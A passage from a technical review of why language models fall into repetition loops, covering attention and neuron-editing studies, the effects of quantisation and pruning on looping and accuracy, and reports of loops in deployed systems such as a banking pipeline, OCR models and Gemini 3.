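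Some other process may produce the first copies, and the copying heads may start contributing once there is text to copy. This would help explain why the self-reinforcement curves reveal so little about how loops start. However, Mahaut and Franzon measured the heads' contributions without removing any heads, so they didn't show that the loops depended on the heads.

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, studied language models that drift into unrelated text when a single word is repeated many times. Language models tend to direct a lot of attention to the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. In Llama 2, each token in a long run of "the" received about as much attention as the first token normally does.

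This confusion can arise because an attention head outputs a weighted average, and the average of identical items is the same whatever the weights. After the first layer, the hundredth "the" in a row therefore has nearly the same internal representation as a "the" that opens the text. A few neurons then give it the unusually large internal values that mark a first token. Zeroing those neurons showed that the large values depend on them. In this case, repetition in the context causes the model to break the pattern and produce garbage, whereas an induction head would continue the pattern.

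### Attention during a loop

In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) mapped attention in selected heads after a loop had formed. Attention fell in narrow stripes on the repeated text at the end of the context. The maps cover only a few heads, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

The team also tested whether loops depend on access to that text. Models cache the information that attention uses from earlier tokens to avoid recalculating it. LoopGuard checks for falling variety and high confidence. When it detects a persistent loop, it deletes the repeated text from the cache but keeps the beginning of the prompt and a sparse sample of the rest.

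The tests used greedy decoding and a limit of 2,500 tokens. In one set of 300 prompts, the model had to list names from long news transcripts in a strict format. In another set of 200, it had to interpret a story, correct itself, expand and repeat.

| Cache method | Names, Qwen3-1.7B | Names, Llama-3.2-1B | Stories, Qwen3-1.7B | Stories, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 100% | 93.5% | 94.7% |
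| Keep the most-attended tokens | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Keep the first and latest tokens | 100% | 100% | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| LoopGuard | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Deleting the repeated text almost eliminated the loops, so these loops depend on the earlier copies remaining in the model's context. Pruning the cache continuously, whether or not a loop had started, still left a loop rate of 79.8%. The high starting rates are weak evidence of how often loops occur in normal use, because the researchers designed the prompts to cause loops, and the story prompts explicitly tell the model to keep repeating a procedure.

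Xu, Wu and colleagues argue that keeping the most-attended tokens makes loops worse, because the repeated text takes space from other text. The loop rate rose slightly on the story prompts, but it also rose with the method that ignores attention and keeps the first and latest tokens, so the evidence for this feedback effect is weak.

### Editing Gemma 4 to stop its loops

Lazaridis and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to remove loops by changing network parts. They targeted loops in Gemma 4's long factual lists, such as the constellation list that ended with 41 entries of Volans. They permanently changed a few weights and then tested complete answers, including answers to prompts they hadn't used to choose the edits.

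They recorded one looping answer from each model and scored its neurons by how much they supported the loop:

score = −the sum over positions of (activation × slope)

The slope is how fast the loop token's log-probability rises with the neuron's activation. If the activation is 2 and the slope is 0.05 at a single position, the score is −0.1, which means zeroing the neuron should lower the loop token's probability by about 10%. The researchers tried edits to the leading candidates and kept the ones that removed loops without harming general ability.

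The edits varied in size. In Gemma 4 E2B, reversing the sign of one neuron's output removed all 13 loops from the 128 answers used to develop the edit. The final version also strengthened a second neuron, which reduced the harm to other tasks. The researchers zeroed three of E4B's 430,080 neurons, and 1,062 neurons in the 31B model. Each layer of the 26B model sends a token through a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts, and the researchers switched off three of the model's 3,840 experts.

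They then kept the edits fixed and tested them with new random seeds on six held-out prompts. For comparison, they made five random edits to each model, using the same layers and the same number of parts. Each cell in the table gives the number of loops in 96 answers.

| Model | Original | Chosen edit | Average random edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 6 | 1 | about 5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 18 | 2 | about 15 |
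| Gemma 4 26B | 9 | 6 | about 6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13 | 3 | about 9 |

Loops fell from 46 to 12 across 384 answers. The chosen edits reduced loops clearly more than random ones in E4B and in the 31B model with reasoning on. In the 26B model, switching off random experts worked as well as the chosen edits.

The test is also narrow for one with 384 answers, because all the loops occurred on the four prompts that reworded earlier ones. After allowing for the small number of prompts, the researchers estimated a reduction of 8.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 18.0. For each model separately, the interval included zero.

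The single-neuron edit did much worse on the held-out prompts than in its first test. Loops in E2B fell only from 6 to 4, because the edit fixed five loops and caused three new ones. The number of answers that ended on their own dropped from 90 to 81. The two-neuron version stopped more loops but had a similar side effect, and its lists were less complete.

Sparse edits also partly worked in another model family. Inverting 100 neurons in Qwen3.5-4B reduced the number of loops that the researchers' detector found in 400 answers from 74 to 42. The edit removed 56 of the original loops but introduced 24 new ones.

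### What a successful edit proves about the cause

If changing a part stops a loop more reliably than changing random parts, the loop depended on that part in the conditions tested, but it may not have started there. In one E2B loop, the model gave a probability of 0.99997 to "Scor", the start of Scorpius. Zeroing the feed-forward part of layer 13 reduced this to 0.017, and layers 14 and 15 were just as important. But permanent edits to these later layers didn't solve the problem. Editing layer 15, for example, only made the model settle on a different constellation.

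The edit that prevented the loop zeroed a neuron in layer 10, which changed the probability of "Scor" by less than 0.0001 at that position. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that the neuron's small effect adds up over hundreds of tokens. The place where the loop word appears most strongly is therefore a poor guide to where an edit can prevent the loop.

Other parts of the network can also keep a loop going when some neurons are disabled. Zeroing the three neurons in layer 10 that most supported looping left 4 of the 13 loops, each stuck on a constellation. In the 31B model, two television prompts produced loops that relied on partly different neurons. Zeroing only the neurons that ranked highly for both prompts left 9 to 11 of the 13 loops, while zeroing all the neurons on either prompt's list removed every loop.

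The rankings were unstable when the researchers repeated their analysis on six looping answers each from E4B and the 31B model. The layer that mattered most never matched the one they had edited. Even between loops on the same prompt, the rank correlation of neurons averaged only 0.06 in E4B and 0.12 in the 31B model, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The scores are useful for finding edits to try, but they don't reveal a fixed loop circuit.

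### Missing facts after the edits

With a higher token limit, the two larger models often stopped failing in one way but began failing in another. Lazaridis and colleagues ran three difficult prompts with reasoning on and limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, which gave 48 answers per version.

| Model | Stuck in a tight or soft loop | Correcting itself until the limit | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, original | 17 | 17 | 14 |
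| 26B, edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 31B, original | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |

The edits reduced exact and list-style loops, but fewer answers finished. Many runs became doom loops over a fact the model apparently couldn't recall, and weakening the tendency to repeat can't supply that fact. The smaller E2B and E4B models kept their improvement at these lengths and nearly always finished.

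The edit also harmed useful repetition. With a 4,000-token limit, the original 31B model completed the constellation list in five of eight runs, after checking off the last letters of the alphabet one by one. The edited model completed it in only one. Another edit, meant to stop the 26B model's endless self-correction, caused new loops in five of eight runs on a list of Pokémon. The parts of the network that support a loop apparently also help the model check its work.

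### Same training text, different behaviour

If the training text alone determined repetition, different models trained on the same text should behave alike. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 existing models by running each from 96 pairs of random tokens. At each step, the test gives the model only the latest two tokens and adds its most probable next token to the sequence. After many steps, the model may reach a token that it then keeps repeating.

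Four small models of similar size had all learned from the Pile, a large public text collection.

| Model | Starts ending on the most common final token | Starts ending on a token that repeats itself |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 46% | 5% |
| RWKV 169M | 47% | 0% |
| Mamba 130M | 57% | 0% |

For both Pythia and RWKV, the most common final token was the line break, but only Pythia kept producing line breaks. The pattern held at other sizes, with at least 36% of starts getting stuck in every Pythia model from 70 million to 1 billion parameters and at most 5% in GPT-Neo models up to 2.7 billion. The network's general design doesn't explain the difference, since Pythia and GPT-Neo are both transformers, the standard type of language model, while RWKV and Mamba are not.

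The census also counts against the high-inflow theory. The most common final token had an inflow in the top 10% in 12 of the 13 models where the comparison was possible, but common words naturally have high inflow. Compared with 50 tokens of similar frequency, the final token had unusually high inflow in only one model.

Vera Zúñiga stresses that these comparisons can't refute an experiment that changes the training. The models also differed in their tokens, training schedules and data order, any of which could matter. The test is far from normal use. With 16 tokens of context instead of two, four of six models no longer got stuck at all, and a nine-token prompt could also change the result. Nobody has established how this measure relates to repetition in ordinary output.

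A Pythia model trained on a version of the Pile with most duplicate documents removed got stuck from 43% of starts, against 46% for the model trained on the ordinary Pile. This small difference may not count against the data explanation, because the smaller collection ran out before training ended, so the model was trained on much of it twice.

The Pythia models are stronger evidence that training data alone doesn't explain repetition. The smaller models repeated more answers in lists than the larger ones, although all were trained on the same text. But data can still have a large effect on the same model, since Llama 2's repetition rate ended at 15% or 54% depending on which instructions it was trained on.

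The two explanations are compatible if the network's copying parts form in response to the training data. Vera Zúñiga cites two studies that make this connection. Aoyama and Wilcox found that the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text determines whether induction heads form. Hernandez and colleagues found that training on the same documents repeatedly damages induction heads disproportionately, and most severely within a certain range of repetition. Repetition within a text and repetition of whole texts may therefore affect copying differently, so a single measure of how repetitive the training data is can't predict how often a model will loop.

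## Experiments on quantised models

A quantised copy starts from the same trained network as the original, so if it loops more, the rounding is responsible. Loop rates are harder to compare between separately developed models, which differ in training, size and design.

### How rounding errors become wrong words

Zhou and colleagues traced the damage from quantisation in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They quantised the models with GPTQ, a common method that rounds weights in turn and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error. The models then completed statements such as "The capital of X is" under greedy decoding.

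The models lost some knowledge even at 4 bits. Compared with the full-precision versions, the 4-bit copy of Llama lost 27% of the facts it had previously got right, and the 4-bit copies of the other three models lost about 12%. The 2-bit copies failed almost completely.

Part of the damage occurs in the feed-forward layers, where each neuron has a gate. The gate multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. A positive total lets the neuron's signal through, and a strongly negative one nearly shuts it off. Suppose a gate has the four weights from the earlier rounding example (0.31, −0.15, 0.05 and −0.40) and receives the inputs 1, 1, 1 and 0.4.

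| Weights | Total at the gate |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 |
| Rebuilt from 4 bits | 0.09 |
| Rebuilt from 2 bits | −0.19 |

The 4-bit total is slightly off, but in the 2-bit Llama over 30% of gates had the wrong sign at the last token of the subject's name, such as a country's. As a result, the wrong neurons fired. Zhou and colleagues compared the most active 1% of neurons in the original and the 2-bit copy and found that fewer than one in five were the same. The 2-bit copy's feed-forward output pointed in a direction unrelated to the original's, while the 4-bit copy's output stayed similar to the original's even for facts that the copy got wrong. The 2-bit copy's attention heads also spread their weight over many tokens instead of focusing on the relevant ones.

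The researchers then applied the model's final scoring step to the output of every layer, to see where the correct answer emerged. In the 4-bit copy, the correct answer gained probability in the middle and late layers, but too slowly, and other words overtook it. In the 2-bit copy, its probability never rose. The 2-bit copy probably fell back on common words because these score highest when the network adds no specific information.

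### Repairs that separate the two failures

If most of a quantised model still works, correcting an early error should restore the right answer. Zhou and colleagues tested this by copying internal values from the full-precision model into the quantised ones, one layer and one token at a time. Corrections in the early layers at the end of the subject's name often restored the answer in the 4-bit model but had almost no effect in the 2-bit model.

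Another test used a version of Llama with only the first few of its 32 layers stored at 2 bits and the rest at full precision. The table gives the share of facts the model still got right.

| Layers stored at 2 bits | Facts the 4-bit copy had kept | Facts the 4-bit copy had lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| First layer | 65.5% | 15.0% |
| First two | 41.7% | 5.3% |
| First four | 10.7% | 1.0% |
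| First six | 2.5% | 0.4% |

The model failed when six early layers were damaged, even though the other 26 were intact. It also failed when the early layers were precise and the later ones were quantised to 2 bits. The signal stayed close to the original until it entered the 2-bit layers, where it collapsed, so the later layers fail even when they receive good input.

The researchers recovered 64% to 81% of the 4-bit copies' lost facts without retraining, by combining two changes. They stored some weights at higher precision, choosing the first two layers in Llama and Mistral and the weights most vulnerable to rounding in Qwen and Gemma. They also amplified the logits from whichever layer was most confident, by a factor of 2 to 9 depending on the model. The recovery figures cover only lost facts, so they don't show whether the changes harmed facts the copies had retained.

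The same protection did not fix the 2-bit copies, and neither did adding small correction matrices to the network. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a collapsed model needs retraining. They found the same difference between 4-bit and 2-bit copies with AWQ, a method that rescales the most important weights before rounding.

Damage also depends on the task. The next table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

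| Test | Full precision | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.4% | 61.4% | 49.1% | 24.2% |
| GSM8K | 56.8% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 1.0% |

The 3-bit copy still answered many knowledge questions but rarely completed a multi-step calculation. At 2 bits, its MMLU score was no better than guessing among four options. On GSM8K, the 2-bit copy produced meaningless numbers and repetitive loops, so the same damage can cause both garbage and repetition.

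### Abandoned answers and hesitation words

A reasoning model writes far more steps than a GSM8K answer needs, so small errors have more chances to accumulate. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) tested five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters at a temperature of 0.6. The smallest, a DeepSeek-R1 distillation of Qwen, was affected most. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0% when it was quantised to 3 bits with AWQ. Its average reasoning trace grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens.

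The 3-bit copy found the right answer but then rejected it or kept searching on 139 problems, which made up 52% of its failures. The full-precision model did this on 19 problems. The researchers used GPT-5 to sort the wrong answers by cause, after adjusting its instructions until it agreed with human labels over 95% of the time.

To find where rounding changes the model's choices, Lotfi and colleagues gave both versions the same text and compared their probabilities at each step:

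divergence = the sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is a token's probability at full precision and q its probability after rounding. The divergence is zero when p and q are equal for every token. The divergence was highest where the quantised copy generated words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and lowest where it generated mathematical symbols. It also rose with the full-precision model's uncertainty (rank correlation 0.92).

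Rounding is more likely to change the chosen token when the model is uncertain. Suppose it raises the logit of "Wait" by 0.5 relative to its only rival. A probability of 1% for "Wait" becomes 1.6%, and greedy decoding still picks the rival, but a probability of 45% becomes 57%, and greedy decoding picks "Wait" instead.

Hesitation words are more common among the leading candidates at uncertain steps, so rounding affects them more than most other words. This doesn't fully explain why they become more frequent, because random errors should lower their logits about as often as they raise them. Lotfi and colleagues present the argument as an intuition, not a complete causal account.

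They did show that hesitation words contribute to the failures. When they subtracted a fixed amount from the logits of 50 of these words, the 3-bit copy's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 47.0% to 61.2%. Its average trace shortened to 12,900 tokens, and it abandoned a correct answer on 58 problems instead of 139. Penalising 50 random tokens had little effect across their tests, while penalising the tokens with the lowest divergence made traces longer and less accurate.

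The penalty recovered just over a third of the lost accuracy, even at the strength that worked best for each copy. Most of the loss therefore has other causes. Full-precision models also wrote shorter traces with the penalty, so rounding seems to strengthen a tendency that models already have.

### Loops in 2-bit reasoning traces

Word-for-word repetition becomes much more common at 2 bits. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Its loop detector flagged any 20-token sequence that appeared at least four times within 1,024 tokens. At full precision, the 8B model solved 92.4% of MATH-500 and the 32B model solved 93.0%. The table shows the results for the 2-bit versions.

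| Model | Temperature | Accuracy | Loop rate | Reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 16.0% | 94.6% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | 17.2% | 90.2% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 60.6% | 28.8% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 65.0% | 18.0% | 13.2% |

Sampling helped the larger model but made little difference to the smaller one, which looped in nine out of ten answers with or without it, so greedy decoding can't be the main reason for a collapse this severe.

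Across the models and benchmarks, accuracy fell most where the loop rate rose most. The correlation between the two changes was −0.85, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This doesn't prove that loops cause wrong answers, because a task too hard for the damaged model could produce both. Accuracy can also fall without loops. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about what a word refers to, the 2-bit Qwen3-32B lost 11 percentage points even though it finished its reasoning normally in 98% of cases.

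Alimaskina and colleagues divided the loops by whether the model had already given an answer. A loop before any answer suggests the model couldn't find a solution, while a loop after one means it kept checking or restating its result instead of stopping. Both kinds became more common at 2 bits. In the 32B model, they occurred mainly on hard mathematics and science, but in the 8B model they spread to almost every benchmark.

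The researchers used this distinction to rescue looping runs. If an answer had appeared before the loop, the software returned it. Otherwise, it restarted the problem with the full-precision model. This raised the 2-bit 8B model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 17.2% to 74.2%. Some of the added correct answers came from the full-precision model, and Alimaskina and colleagues say that models this badly damaged relied mostly on the restart.

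In another test, each 2-bit copy received a short plan written by the full-precision model. The 32B copy's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 80.6%, more than the 73.2% it reached with the rescue alone. The 8B copy improved only to 26.4%, so even with a plan it usually couldn't carry out the solution, whereas the 32B copy often could.

Loops also cancelled the speed gain from quantisation. In the tests where the 2-bit copies were unstable but still partly useful, the average trace grew from about 1,800 to 12,200 tokens. Each token took less time to produce, but the whole answer took over four times as long as at full precision.

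A short length limit hides much of this effect. On GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, raising the limit from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens improved the full-precision 32B model's accuracy. The 2-bit copy's traces became much longer, but its accuracy hardly changed.

### Repetition late in long responses

Zheng and colleagues measured how repetition builds up within a response, counting a token as repeated if it belonged to the third or later copy of an identical 32-token passage. In a 2-bit Qwen3-1.7B, repeated tokens made up 6.7% of the first 4,000 tokens and 21.1% of those after the first 8,000. They had already calibrated this model by adjusting its weights one block of the network at a time to keep each block's output close to the original's.

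They attribute the problem to drift. A quantised copy makes small errors, and each one becomes part of the context for the next token. The longer the response, the less its context resembles the copy's training text. Retraining on fixed example answers doesn't help much, because it doesn't train the copy to continue from its own mistakes.

Their method, OnQ, trains the copy on its own output instead:

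1. The quantised copy writes a response to a prompt.
2. The full-precision original reads that response and gives its own next-token probabilities at every position.
3. Training moves the copy's probabilities towards the original's.
4. The updated copy writes new responses, and the process repeats.

The training loss for each candidate token combines two versions of the divergence above:

loss = a × p × ln(p / q) + (1 − a) × q × ln(q / p), with a = p / (p + q)

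If the original gives a token a probability p of 0.4 and the copy gives it a probability q of 0.1, a is 0.8 and the first term gets most of the weight. The first term is better at raising probabilities that are far too low, and the second is better at lowering those that are far too high.

Within 100 training steps, repeated tokens fell to about 1% at every position. On MATH-500, the fully trained copy gave repetitive wrong answers on 2.4% of the problems. Copies retrained on fixed answers did so on 11.4% to 54.0%, depending on the method.

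In a closer comparison, two runs started from the same calibrated copy and used the same loss and number of response tokens. Training on fixed answers reached 61.0% on MATH-500, and training on the copy's own output reached 69.4%. The two runs used different prompts, so the source of the responses may not explain the whole gap. Still, a 2-bit network with 1.7 billion parameters can avoid most of these loops, so neither its size nor its low precision makes them inevitable.

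### Model size and the rounding method

Smaller models usually lose more performance than larger ones when quantised to the same number of bits. The table gives Zheng and colleagues' average scores on nine benchmarks. At full precision, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 67.6 and Qwen3-8B averaged 81.8.

| Method | 1.7B at 3 bits | 8B at 3 bits | 1.7B at 2 bits | 8B at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to the nearest level | 3.7 | 18.4 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
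| GPTQ | 16.1 | 76.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| AutoRound | 52.0 | 74.3 | 11.8 | 33.9 |
| Calibration | 54.6 | 75.6 | 23.4 | 50.1 |
| Calibration, then OnQ | 60.8 | 79.2 | 45.2 | 70.7 |

AutoRound learns from sample text whether to round each weight up or down. At 3 bits, the small model lost 51 points with GPTQ and 16 with AutoRound, while the large model lost 5 and 7. Size affected the loss with both methods, but most of the small model's 51-point loss came from using GPTQ.

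Larger models don't always withstand quantisation better. With each weight simply rounded to the nearest 3-bit level, Qwen3-4B averaged 45.1, far above the 8B model's 18.4. After OnQ, the 2-bit 4B model scored 65.0, higher than the 8B model scored with any other 2-bit method.

At 2 bits, Qwen3-8B averages from 2.1 to 70.7 depending on the method, so the number of bits alone doesn't determine whether a model collapses. This fits Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that a collapsed copy needs retraining, but AutoRound's average of 33.9 shows that better rounding can prevent part of the collapse by itself.

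### Why two studies disagree about one model

The choice of method probably also explains why Alimaskina and colleagues report 17.2% on MATH-500 for a 2-bit Qwen3-8B, while Zheng and colleagues report 1.5%. Both groups describe their quantised models as GPTQ or GPTQ-style.

Zheng and colleagues made their own quantised copy, but Alimaskina and colleagues used ready-made ones from The Kaitchup, a newsletter about running AI models cheaply. The Kaitchup states that it rounded the weights of a related 2-bit model, QwQ-32B, with AutoRound and used GPTQ only as the file format. If it made its Qwen3 copies the same way, the fair comparison is with Zheng and colleagues' AutoRound scores.

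| 2-bit copy of Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, made by Zheng and colleagues' team | 1.3% | 1.5% | 6.2% |
| AutoRound, made by the same team | 60.9% | 34.0% | 19.2% |
| Ready-made copy from The Kaitchup | 52.7% | 17.2% | 17.2% |

The ready-made copy is much closer to AutoRound than to GPTQ on GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, but falls about halfway between them on MATH-500. Several other differences could account for its lower MATH-500 score. The teams probably used different sample texts for the rounding, and the two studies used different top-p settings. Zheng and colleagues also ran some of their untrained copies with a limit of 8,192 tokens instead of 32,768. The Kaitchup's QwQ-32B has a separate scale for every 32 weights, compared with every 128 in Zheng and colleagues' copies, but smaller groups should reduce the rounding error and so favour The Kaitchup's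 copy, which scored lower.

### Spending the bits unevenly

Where a quantised model keeps its precision can matter as much as its total number of bits. In January 2025, the company Unsloth released very low-precision copies of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. A copy with every layer rounded to about 1.58 bits per weight looped endlessly. Another of similar size worked because it kept the most sensitive layers at higher precision and rounded the rest further. This was a developer's demonstration, not a controlled study, but because the copies were similar in size, the total number of bits is unlikely to explain the loops.

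Unsloth's recipe may not transfer to small models. It rounds DeepSeek-R1's feed-forward experts most heavily, and each token uses only a few of those experts. In Llama-3.1-8B, every token passes through the same feed-forward layers. When Zhou and colleagues reduced only those layers to 2 bits, the model lost all the facts that had already proved fragile at 4 bits.

Developers now publish 2-bit copies for demanding work. Intel's *Qwen3.8 27B q2ks AutoRound* comes with instructions for connecting the model to OpenClaw, a program that runs AI agents. *GSQ*, a collection from the Austrian research group ISTA-DASLab, includes 2-bit copies of the very large models Kimi K2.5 and K2.6. A smaller release that uses the same method, *Qwen3 8B GGUF GSQ*, reassigns weights to different rounding levels without changing the file size or format.

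Set-up instructions and downloads show that developers consider 2 bits practical for such tasks, but they don't show how often the copies loop. Benchmark scores are better evidence. The 2-bit Qwen3-8B that Zheng and colleagues retrained with OnQ solved 44% of recent AIME problems and 55% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, compared with 72% and 74% for the full-precision model. A 2-bit model can therefore do difficult work, though with a substantial loss of accuracy.

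### Pruned models

Pruning, which removes parts of a model instead of storing every weight less precisely, also increases repetition. *FOCUS & RePAIR* compared an ordinary Llama model with pruned versions further trained on Alpaca, the instruction set mentioned earlier. Each model continued Wikipedia passages for 200 tokens. The table shows how many outputs consisted largely of one repeated phrase.

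| Model | Top-p 0.9 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.9% | 26.6% |
| Parts removed within layers | 12.4% | 63.1% |
| Whole layers removed | 15.4% | 63.7% |

The extra training probably did not cause the increase, since training on Alpaca made Llama 2 much less repetitive in the experiments by Li and colleagues. Pruning more than doubled repetition under both decoding rules, but greedy decoding still produced at least four times as many repetitive outputs as sampling.

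The paper separates the chance of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it:

chance of a repetitive output ≤ chance of entering a loop × (highest chance of staying at any step)^(number of steps needed)

Pruning could make a model more likely to enter a loop and to stay in it. A pruned model may give some probability to words that the original would almost never use, and one of those words can start a loop. It may also clearly prefer one continuation where the original rated several good ones almost equally. This leaves fewer ways out of a loop and, under top-p sampling, can help keep the model in it.

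To test how fragile the entry into a loop is, the researchers found the start of each loop in the unpruned model's output, replaced two tokens with other highly ranked candidates, and let the model continue. Repetitive outputs fell from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% under sampling. The greedy result is more convincing, because a sampling decoder might have avoided the loop on a second attempt even without the replacements.

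Training can also remove much of the repetition caused by pruning without restoring the pruned parts. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B with a quarter of its width removed, ordinary distillation from the full model left 7.3% of sampled outputs repetitive. The paper's two methods lowered this to 0.57%. One gives more weight to tokens the original model is confident about, and the other trains the pruned model to prefer a good continuation over a repetitive one from the point where a loop began. Accuracy on other tasks barely changed, but perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.1.

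### Which bit widths are safe

None of these experiments found serious damage at 8 bits. Rounding only the weights to 4 bits is usually safe, though a model may lose individual facts. Accuracy and trace length stayed close to their full-precision values in the 1.5-billion-parameter model tested by Lotfi and colleagues. Ettifouri and colleagues tested a 4-bit model of the same size, and it hardly looped.

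But "4-bit" sometimes means also rounding the values passed between layers and the cached information from earlier tokens. Lotfi and colleagues found that, with everything at 4 bits, the average score over five benchmarks fell from 48.5% to 38.2% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 63.5% to 51.4% in the 7-billion one. The score of a 14-billion-parameter model did not fall.

The effect of 3-bit quantisation is less predictable. The software company Quesma measured how often a quantised Qwen model and its original would draw the same next token at temperature 1. Two draws from the original match 48.5% of the time, and the quantised copies stayed close to that rate until a sharp drop at around 3 bits. But models with 7 billion or more parameters often remain useful at this precision. In Lotfi and colleagues' tests with AWQ, the Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters lost 4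 to 6 points on average, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost almost 20.

A model's size and the quantisation method aren't enough to predict the result. With GPTQ at 3 bits, Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K fell from 56.8% to 10.2%, but Qwen3-8B's fell only from 95.7% to 94.9%. The models have almost the same number of parameters, but they come from different developers, the teams that quantised them used different calibration texts, and Qwen wrote out long reasoning while Llama was given five worked examples. Any of these could explain part of the difference.

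At 2 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters or fewer needs retraining, and even then it performs clearly worse than the original. Without retraining, Qwen3-32B at 2 bits kept almost all its accuracy on easy questions, but its accuracy on the 2026 AIME fell from 70% to 17%. A bit width that is safe for short answers may therefore fail on long reasoning.

The effect of greedy decoding on moderately quantised models is unclear. The reasoning studies mostly sampled at a temperature of 0.6, and Alimaskina and colleagues compared temperatures only at 2 bits, where the smaller model had already collapsed. To find out whether quantisation makes greedy decoding riskier, researchers would need to run the same model at 16, 4 and 3 bits with both greedy decoding and sampling, using the same detector and length limit throughout.

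## Reports from systems in use

The experiments described so far used prompts and settings that researchers chose. Developers and users run into loops in real use, such as long coding sessions and batch jobs, and they describe failures that no benchmark covers. But few of them record how many requests succeeded, so most reports give no loop rate. People also rarely post about software that works, and those with a broken system tend to change several things at once.

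### Loops in a banking system

Wang, Zou and Min (2025), in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, give one of the few repetition rates from a working system. At the Chinese software company Sunline, they used a fine-tuned model with greedy decoding to describe the code behind financial transactions, in batches of 20. Loops slowed 75% to 80% of the test runs, and the processing time rose from 28 minutes to between 40 and 160 minutes. The paper is unclear whether these times are for one transaction or a whole batch.

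The percentages are shares of runs, not requests. Each run sends many requests to the model, and a single loop can delay the run. If a run sent 200 requests and each had a 0.7% chance of looping, about 75% of runs would contain a loop.

The loops took three forms. When the model listed the rules for unfreezing an account, rules 17 to 22 repeated rules 11 to 16 under new numbers, and then the cycle started again. When it listed the methods that a piece of code calls, it wrote one name seven times, moved on to a correct one, wrote the first name three more times, moved on again, and then repeated the first name until it reached the limit, so even greedy decoding left this loop twice before getting stuck. When it wrote flow charts in a text format where every "if" needs a closing "endif", it kept writing "endif" lines, though several in a row can be correct.

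A penalty on tokens already used stopped only the loops in the account rules. Beam search stopped all three kinds of loop, but only with a setting that ends the search once five complete texts exist. Without that setting, the repetition rate was still 60%.

### Small models that read documents

Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, measured loops in models that turn page images into text. They used 496 pages in Brazilian Portuguese, including handwriting and legal documents. A page counted as a failure if the output reached the 8,192-token limit and contained repeated passages. The table shows six models before the team trained any of them further. The score measures how closely the output matches the correct text, and 1 is a perfect match.

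| Model | Pages that looped | Score |
|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.41% | 0.823 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.42% | 0.839 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.60% | 0.549 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.65% | 0.829 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 11.69% | 0.623 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33.96% | 0.214 |

The smaller Qwen3 model looped twice as often as the larger one, but in the Qwen2.5 family the smaller model looped less. The smaller Qwen2.5 model looped on only three pages yet scored far below the larger one, so a low loop rate doesn't mean that a model reads well.

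Further training raised the loop rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Gemma 3 4B looped on 52% of pages after the team trained a small set of added weights, but on 16% after they retrained the whole network. They then trained the model to prefer better transcriptions, with looping ones among the rejected examples, and the rate fell to 4%.

Of the two models that the team finally released, the first looped on two pages and the second on one. Quantisation changed neither count, and it cut the cost per page by 22% for the first model and 12% for the second. The team tried only 8-bit and 4-bit versions and reported the best one for each model, so this result doesn't conflict with the collapse of 2-bit models.

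Loops also slow down other people's requests. A server processes many pages at once, and each uses more memory as its output grows. A looping page's output grows until it reaches the limit, leaving less memory for the others. Cardoso and colleagues found that one looping request could nearly double the processor time and cost of a whole set of requests.

Loops also raise the average output length. If a normal page takes 800 tokens (an invented figure) and 5.65% of pages run to 8,192, the average is about 1,220 tokens, or 52% more than without loops.

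### Gemini 3

Large commercial models also loop in use. Tommy Asai reported in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that 3% to 5% of requests looped when a program sent over 100 at once. The prompts were programming exercises, and the temperature was 0. On a problem about flipping the bits of a number, the model checked its solution for 67108863, then 67108864, then 134217727, found it correct each time and never gave its answer. Reasoning used 15,356 of the 16,233 tokens.

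The service then returned part of the unfinished reasoning as the answer, because the label marking it as reasoning was missing. This second failure is a software fault, whatever caused the loop. A Google employee tried to reproduce the loop without the exact prompt and settings, but couldn't. Another user said the loops had not occurred when the model first came out. That would suggest Google changed something, but nobody outside the company can check this.

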